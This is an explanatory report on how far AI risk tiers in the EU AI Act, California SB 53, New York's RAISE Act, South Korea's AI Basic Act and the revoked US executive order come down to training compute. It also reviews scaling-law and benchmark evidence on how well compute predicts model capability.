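# How far AI risk tiers reduce to compute, model size and a few benchmark scores

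## What a risk tier is and how it can come down to one number

A risk tier is a category that a law or an AI developer assigns to a model, and it determines which duties or safeguards apply. The model is the trained core of an AI system such as a chatbot. It consists of a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the code that runs them. Most models fall in a bottom tier with light duties. The developers of the few models in an upper tier may have to notify a regulator, test for dangerous abilities, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents.

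Governments and companies both do this sorting. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risks they pose, and general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law. Models in the upper general-purpose tier are called "systemic-risk models". The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Companies set out their own schemes in safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

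Rule-makers sort models into tiers because finding out what a model can do takes expert testers, time and money, and nobody can spend that on every model. Testing a finished model also comes too late for some decisions, such as whether the developer should guard it against theft during training. So rule-makers look for a proxy, meaning a quantity they measure in place of the thing they care about because it is easier to observe. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites a precedent in pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration, and starts a thorough assessment of the ecological risk only if it has. The concentration is the proxy, and passing the set level is the trigger, meaning the condition that starts the fuller assessment or moves the case into a higher class.

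### What there is to measure

Tier-makers care about dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, such as being able to help substantially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A capability threshold is a level of such ability, usually described in words, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Many of these descriptions are based on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the other resources open to them, such as a search engine or a textbook. Researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only the other resources. These studies are slow, and their results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do. The results can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies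 added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

Benchmarks are cheaper. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as school mathematics problems, with a scoring rule, and anyone can use the scores to compare models. However, developers have some control over their models' scores. Heim and Koessler warn that a company might adjust its result on a particular benchmark to escape regulation while barely changing what the model can do.

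Further still from the danger, and easier again to observe, are the size of the model and the work that went into making it. Size usually means the number of parameters. The work is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training took, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

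Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, uses about 2. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, uses about 4. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) derives the figure this way, as does *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper.

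The European Commission (2025) works through a small case in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, and comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The model with a sixth of the parameters took 1.7 times the compute, so size and compute can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

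The formula gives a rough but good estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. Anyone who knows N and D can do the calculation. *UberWeb* (2026), for example, lists training compute for twelve small models, from 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B.

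Much of compute's appeal is that it is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and Heim and Koessler add that the owner of a data centre could check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that 10²⁶ FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny by mid-2025. The Commission also used compute to define which models count as general-purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that it preferred a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, with a condition on the kinds of output a model can generate, to a list of tasks. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission conceded compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality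 and capabilities".

### The chain from compute to risk

Compute can stand in for risk only through a chain of intermediate steps, because it does no harm by itself. More compute lowers the model's prediction error, the quantity that training reduces. Lower error brings general ability across many tasks, which brings dangerous capability with it. How much risk that capability creates depends on who has access to the model, how it behaves and what safeguards surround it. Heim and Koessler, who treat general and dangerous capability as one step, conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the correlations in the chain is perfect.

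Each link can fail while the others hold.

- **Compute to prediction error.** Larger training runs do reach lower error, but the relation holds for a given method. With better data or a better design, a developer reaches the same error with fewer operations, so a fixed line lets more and more able models pass beneath it.
- **Prediction error to general ability.** Performance on some tasks has got worse as models grew, and on others it has seemed to jump. Erben and colleagues judge that compute predicts scores pooled over many tasks, though weakly, and is unreliable for any single task. They cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after further training that added about 2% to its compute. Developers can also raise ability through inference compute, the operations a trained model uses when it answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026)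 finds no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to it.
- **General ability to dangerous capability.** A specialised tool can be strong in one hazardous field and useless outside it. AI tools built for particular biological tasks generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, Heim and Koessler note, so a line drawn for chatbots would miss them.
- **Dangerous capability to risk.** The same model poses different risks behind a monitored service and as a free download. Its propensity matters as well, meaning what it tends to do as distinct from what it is able to do. So do the number and skill of people who want to misuse it, and how well society can absorb an attack.

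Small weaknesses add up along such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links had a correlation of 0.9, which is very high, and that each quantity depended linearly on the one before it and on nothing earlier. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and compute would account for only about 43% of the variation in risk.

Researchers disagree about whether and how to use such a proxy. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds three camps: those who think compute thresholds work if governments design them well, those who would avoid them as poor proxies, and those who would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) falls in the third camp, recommending against relying on compute alone and saying it works best as a first screen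 that takes little effort. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more critical of thresholds that count only the compute used in initial bulk training. It treats them as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, arguing that later training and inference compute have since grown in relative importance.

### Three kinds of reduction

A tier can reduce to a proxy in three ways, and people who complain that "it's all just compute" often confuse them.

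Reduction by text means the rule names only the proxy. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, applied its reporting duties to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could determine the tier from the operation count and the type of data, and no test of the model's abilities could change it.

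A tier reduces to a proxy in practice when the rule includes other criteria but only the proxy decides cases. Under the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate models using a list of other criteria. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the tier, which the developer may contest. Yet Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that the compute threshold was the most concrete route into the tier, and so perhaps the one that would matter most in the near term. If every model in the tier turns out to have entered by that route, the tier has reduced to compute in practice.

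Reduction by correlation happens when measures that look different move together statistically, so that adding more of them adds little information. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute among the Commission's criteria for designating a model. Under the formula above, any two of these determine the third if training runs through the data once. If developers also kept to a constant ratio, say 20 tokens per parameter, then C would equal 120 × N², and all three criteria would rank models in the same order. But the ratio varies widely, and the Commission's two examples had about 870 and 60,000 tokens per parameter. The three criteria therefore hold about two numbers' worth of information.

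Reading the rule settles the question of text, and checking a record of decisions settles the question of practice. The question of correlation requires measurements from many models.

### Counting the mistakes of a cut-off

Any proxy for a risk tier can put a harmless model in the upper tier or leave a dangerous one out. The table below shows how to count both kinds of error, using twenty invented models and invented results from a full assessment of each.

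*Invented data: training compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, and whether a full assessment finds a dangerous capability*

| Model | Compute | Dangerous? | Model | Compute | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | no | K | 12 | no |
| B | 0.5 | no | L | 15 | yes |
| C | 0.8 | no | M | 20 | no |
| D | 2 | yes | N | 25 | no |
| E | 3 | no | O | 30 | yes |
| F | 4 | no | P | 40 | no |
| G | 5 | no | Q | 60 | yes |
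| H | 6 | no | R | 80 | yes |
| I | 8 | yes | S | 150 | no |
| J | 9 | no | T | 300 | yes |

Seven of the twenty models are dangerous. A cut-off at 10²⁵ FLOP (10 in the table's units) puts the ten models from K to T in the upper tier. Five of those (K, M, N, P and S) are harmless, while two dangerous models, D and I, are in the lower tier. Moving the cut-off changes the counts as follows.

*The same invented models under four cut-offs*

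| Cut-off (FLOP) | Models in upper tier | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Raising the cut-off spares more of the harmless models but misses more of the dangerous ones. The cut-off at 5 × 10²⁵ makes the fewest mistakes in total, five, but it is the best choice only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a dangerous model is three times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the lowest cut-off is best, with a weighted total of 10 compared with 11, 13 and 19 for the others. That weight can't be derived from the data, and it depends partly on what the tier requires, since five needless sets of expensive safeguards are a much heavier burden than five needless notifications. This is why Heim and Koessler would attach only cheap, reversible duties to a crude proxy and use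 capability tests to choose lasting safeguards.

No single cut-off can both catch model D and release model S, because D ranks below S. Lowering the cut-off enough to catch D also brings in ten harmless models, while raising it enough to release S leaves only model T above it. Correcting both mistakes would require a measure that ranks D above S.

Unlike the reader of the table, a real regulator can't see the "Dangerous?" column for every model. Crossing the line triggers a full assessment, which most models below it never get. The regulator can therefore find out which models it included needlessly, but may not notice a dangerous model like D until someone misuses it.

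## How laws decide which models fall in the upper tier

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to sort models, but they give it different legal weight. California makes it part of the definition of the upper tier, while the EU treats it only as evidence that a model has some other property, and a developer may try to rebut that evidence.

### The EU's definition and its presumption

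A model falls in the EU AI Act's upper tier if it has what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out both routes.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. A model qualifies if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, whatever those models can do. The definition does not refer to any weapon, cyberattack or amount of uplift. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it expects this standard to change as models improve.

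The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to measure these capabilities. It leaves the Commission to specify them in delegated acts, regulations it can adopt without reopening the law. For now, compute is the only measure with a numerical threshold, the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. It calls the compute threshold an initial one that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

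A fixed compute threshold will increasingly include models that don't meet a definition based on the most advanced models. As training runs grow, more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP every year, but the number that match the most advanced ones need not grow.

### Notifying the Commission

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies allocate compute well before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify the Commission then if the estimate passes 10²⁵.

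A company that expects to stay below the compute threshold must keep tracking its model's total compute, even after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, even if the provider gives later versions new names.

The guidelines also settle what goes into the count. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 training examples, keeps the best 10 and doesn't publish them, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission leaves out compute spent on:

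- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model
- exploratory research that only teaches the developer's staff something
- training a "parent" model whose outputs then train a smaller one, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers during training.

Inference compute spent on answering users doesn't count either.

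The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. That precision is a little odd given that the Commission tolerates a 30% error. A company that estimates 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith, and so files no notice, might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Article 52, read literally, requires notice whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it, but the European Commission reads it more narrowly. Under a footnote to the guidelines, only two events can trigger the duty until a delegated act adds other measures: passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. In published answers to companies' questions, the Commission also tells providers below 10²⁵ FLOP that it does not expect them to notify it or follow the tier's safety and security rules unless it has designated their model.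 Its *General FAQ* calls the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition".

Under the guidelines, a developer whose model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matches the leading models on every test doesn't have to file anything. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could prefer the literal reading. Until a case reaches the court, though, companies have little reason to read the law more strictly than their regulator does.

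### Arguing a model out of the tier

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notice to the Commission that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results to support this, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

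The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Officials will also consider how far the model's total compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider of a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ presumably has an easier case than the provider of one at 9 × 10²⁵ with the same benchmark scores.

The Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk of a model in the tier, not as a reason to take it out. The tier's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider files arguments against the classification, and they end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted those arguments. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

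This procedure can remove a harmless model from the upper tier. Only designation can add a capable model that falls below the threshold, since its provider has no reason to raise the matter.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the part of the Act that governs these decisions. The Commission must take seven criteria into account:

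- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use
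- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a passing score. Its one numerical presumption, based on 10,000 business users, settles only one criterion and does not by itself put a model in the tier. The European Commission therefore has wide discretion. In its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it accepted that some models below the threshold might pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools). It has since written that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models behind AI agents.

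A provider may ask for a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and must bring new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model above 10²⁵ FLOP whose provider failed to notify it. The provider could be fined, but compute would still have decided the model's tier. Testing whether the EU's tier extends beyond compute therefore requires finding designations based on the annex.

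### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission's public guidance on the AI Act announces no designation of a model on grounds other than compute. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, one of its most recent explanations, covers the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. It describes notifications from providers and technical discussions with them, but mentions no designated model.

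Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's web page for the article doesn't link to one, and none appears to be public. The AI Office must have some working record, because Mätzler reports that the office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions in its first information requests. But outsiders can't see which models are in the tier, how each one got there, or whether any provider has successfully argued that its model should be left out.

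It is still early, and the Commission may yet use its discretion. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act lets the Commission place models in the EU's upper tier based on capability, reach and several other criteria besides compute. On the available evidence, though, the tier reduces to compute in practice, because compute is the only criterion known to have brought any model in. This conclusion rests partly on the Commission's silence, and a single well-documented designation under Annex XIII would weaken it.

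### The dispute over 10²⁵

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which takes account of the delays the EU agreed to in 2026 for other parts of the Act, mentions the power to change the threshold but announces no change.

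Pressure to revise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models goes back at least to the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision.

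In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, which might supplement the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable law.

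People who agree that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Recital 111 gives two examples of changes that might justify an adjustment: better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so a regulator who wants to cover models with that ability should lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10²⁵ FLOP for models well behind the leading ones, so a regulator who wants to cover only the leading models should raise it.

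The Act's relative definition favours raising the compute threshold, because it covers models that match the most advanced ones, and a model that qualified in 2023 may now be far behind them. But if that older model could help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models appear. A regulator who raises the threshold to keep pace with the leading models removes such models from the tier while they are still dangerous. Compute would still decide which models fall in the tier under any new threshold.

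### Two smaller EU lines

The guidelines add two thresholds of the Commission's own, and it treats both as indications only.

One threshold, 10²³ FLOP of training compute, is used to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The Commission chose it because that is the compute typically needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and another recital treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Compute is therefore a proxy for model size, which is itself a proxy for generality.

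At the 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, the Commission lets capability override compute in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an exceptionally versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is. At the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the upper tier, a model above the threshold leaves the tier only if its provider successfully challenges the classification, and a model below it enters only if the Commission decides that it should. Capability therefore affects classification more directly at the lower threshold than at the upper one, where the stakes are higher.

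The other threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. In principle, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was in the upper tier, the new model is too, and its provider must notify the Commission.

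The compute limit is very high for large models. A company could use up to about 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original training compute, to modify Llama 3.1 405B without becoming a provider. That exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a new model. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute uses a third of 10²⁵ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it faces a stricter limit than a better-informed competitor.

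The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion. But a small amount of further training can change a model a great deal, as in the mathematics case that Erben and colleagues cite. That training used about 2% of the original compute, so an outside company could have done it without becoming a provider.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It uses training compute directly in its definition of a frontier model, rather than as grounds for a presumption. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

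The law then divides the developers of these models by revenue. All of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

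SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but this definition only governs what developers have to plan for and report. The tier itself depends on an operation count and a revenue figure. No finding about a model's abilities can move it into or out of the tier, no agency can designate a model, and no developer can rebut a classification based on the count. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but changing them takes a new law.

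California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. SB 53 kept a compute test but used it to impose lighter duties. That fits Heim and Koessler's advice to base only inexpensive, reversible duties on a crude proxy, but it does not address Newsom's objection about smaller models.

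New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used developers' spending on compute as well as the number of operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended law uses California's figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect in January 2027, so there are no cases yet. Here too, the text of the law ties the upper tier to set figures and leaves little to be decided in practice.

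### The US federal government

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was closer to the EU's approach than its reporting threshold suggests. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size and partly by danger. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

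For reporting, however, the order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions. Until it did, only the operation count and the type of training data determined whether a model had to be reported. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach the general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

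The department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the order's text, reporting therefore depended only on compute for as long as the requirement lasted, even though the order's definition did not rest on compute alone.

Proposals in Congress have used the same threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit "advanced" AI systems to a federal testing programme. The bill defines these as systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Testers would examine dangerous capabilities directly, but only in systems above that threshold.

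### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. On its own, the statute would be another law whose text defines the upper tier only by training compute.

Under South Korea's decree, a system must reach 10²⁶ FLOP to enter the upper tier, but compute alone is not enough. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. In the EU, passing the compute threshold is normally enough to put a model in the tier, and the Commission can also designate a model that has not passed it.

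When the law took effect, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions. But the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that training Grok 4, a model from the US company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to meet the law's compute condition. Either the additional conditions kept Grok 4 out or the ministry did not accept outside estimates of compute. Because of those additional conditions, the tier does not reduce to compute in the text of the law. It is too early to say that it does in practice, since no model was in the tier at that point.

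The law has a separate category of "high-impact" AI, which depends on use in fields such as health care and energy, not on compute.

### The laws side by side

The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the American and Korean thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold but below the others.

*How each law places models in its upper tier*

| Law | Written criteria | What decides cases | Inference compute | Reduction to a proxy |
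|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or designation using seven criteria | Training compute, as far as the public record goes | Not counted when the model answers users; counted when a developer generates private training data | In practice |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the full duties | The same two numbers | Not counted when the model answers users | By text |
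| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | The same two numbers, from January 2027 | Not counted when the model answers users | By text |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, the most advanced technology, and serious and widespread risk | Not yet clear; no model met the conditions in January 2026 | Not counted when the system answers users | Not by text; too early to judge practice |
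| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | For reporting: more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ with mainly biological sequence data | Operation count and type of data | Not counted when the model answers users | By text |

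## How well training compute predicts capability

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute can generally do more. The evidence for this starts with scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's average error well but are a poor guide to which tasks it can do.

### What scaling laws establish

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, which engineers call the loss, is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, this error follows a power law: as compute, data or model size increases, the error falls in proportion to a negative power of that resource. For compute, the relation has the form

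error = a × C⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from real runs. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the error by about 0.89. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP cuts the error by the same 11% as going from 10²¹ to 10²², though it takes a thousand times as much extra compute. Because the relation is so regular, a developer can fit it to cheap runs and estimate what an expensive run will achieve before paying for it.

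A fuller version gives parameters and data separate terms. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cite it in roughly this form:

error = F + g/Nᵅ + h/Dᵝ

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, F is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer can use the same amount to train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot, and get different errors. Compute therefore determines the error only when the split between model size and data, the model's design and the quality of the data are fixed.

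Neither formula refers to any particular skill, and a skill can appear abruptly even while the error falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, and at 97% it finishes 54%. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see almost no success and then a rapid rise. Scaling laws can't predict this change on their own because they don't specify how many steps the task has or how accuracy on each step depends on the model's average error.

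Benchmark scores follow training compute less regularly than prediction error does. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which scores were noisy and only weakly tied to this error. In the paper's own data, some models that had only been pretrained scored lower than others that took less compute.

### Compute and scores across many models

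Mertens and colleagues compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After controlling for release date and developer, they found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That increase would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 10% to about 20%.

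Scores vary widely around that average. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample and 45% among major developers. Newer models also tend to be larger, so they calculated these shares with a method that divides credit between overlapping explanations. Compute, date and developer together left 47% of the variation in the whole sample unexplained.

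They also express the leftover variation as a difference in compute. Among the major developers, again allowing for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. An efficient model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above California's. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold.

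The sample has some weaknesses. Most of the models are variants of others. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the models were derived from only 211 base models. The study also left out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their training compute doesn't include that work. For 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, the compute figures are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

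One of those estimates, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, matters a great deal. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 80–90% of the performance of the leading models. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last, and find that extra compute alone would explain more than the whole improvement. But they put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of training compute, lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a sixtieth as much. Epoch later put the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below that of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

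If the rest of the regression stays the same, Epoch's listed figure would cut compute's share of the improvement to about 60%, while 5 × 10²⁶ would make it about 88%. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models, compute was still the largest source of progress at the frontier. So compute seems to have accounted for most of the improvement in models up to early 2025, but its exact share is uncertain.

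Zhang and colleagues used newer data to estimate how well the best models, rather than average ones, perform at each level of compute. Their data covered six benchmarks and about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to March 2026, nearly all with downloadable parameters. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve giving the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall below, after any further training by their developers.

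On four of the six benchmarks, this ceiling barely changed between quarters. The best scores of newer open models mostly stayed below curves fitted to models from before April 2025. Mathematics was the main exception. Between the earliest and latest models, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that gain may come from developers training models of the same size on more data, which also takes more compute.

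Compute thus seems to limit what a model can know more firmly than how well it can reason. A compute threshold may remain useful for some time if a dangerous task mainly requires broad knowledge, but models below the threshold may be able to do the task much sooner if it mainly requires working through hard problems. In either case, a regulator can use the curves to estimate roughly how good a model with a given amount of compute could be, but the model may be much worse.

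### Smaller runs that produced better models

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in February and August 2025, are the clearest recent case in which ranking two models by training compute gives the wrong order. GPT-5 is more capable, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-4.5 "very likely used more training compute than GPT-5". This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published either figure.

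GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on its high-effort setting.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much capability extra compute adds when the training method stays the same. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and found that a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points on average. At that rate, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times its compute to reach GPT-5's score, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Using each generation's own estimate instead gives a range of 16 to 106 times.

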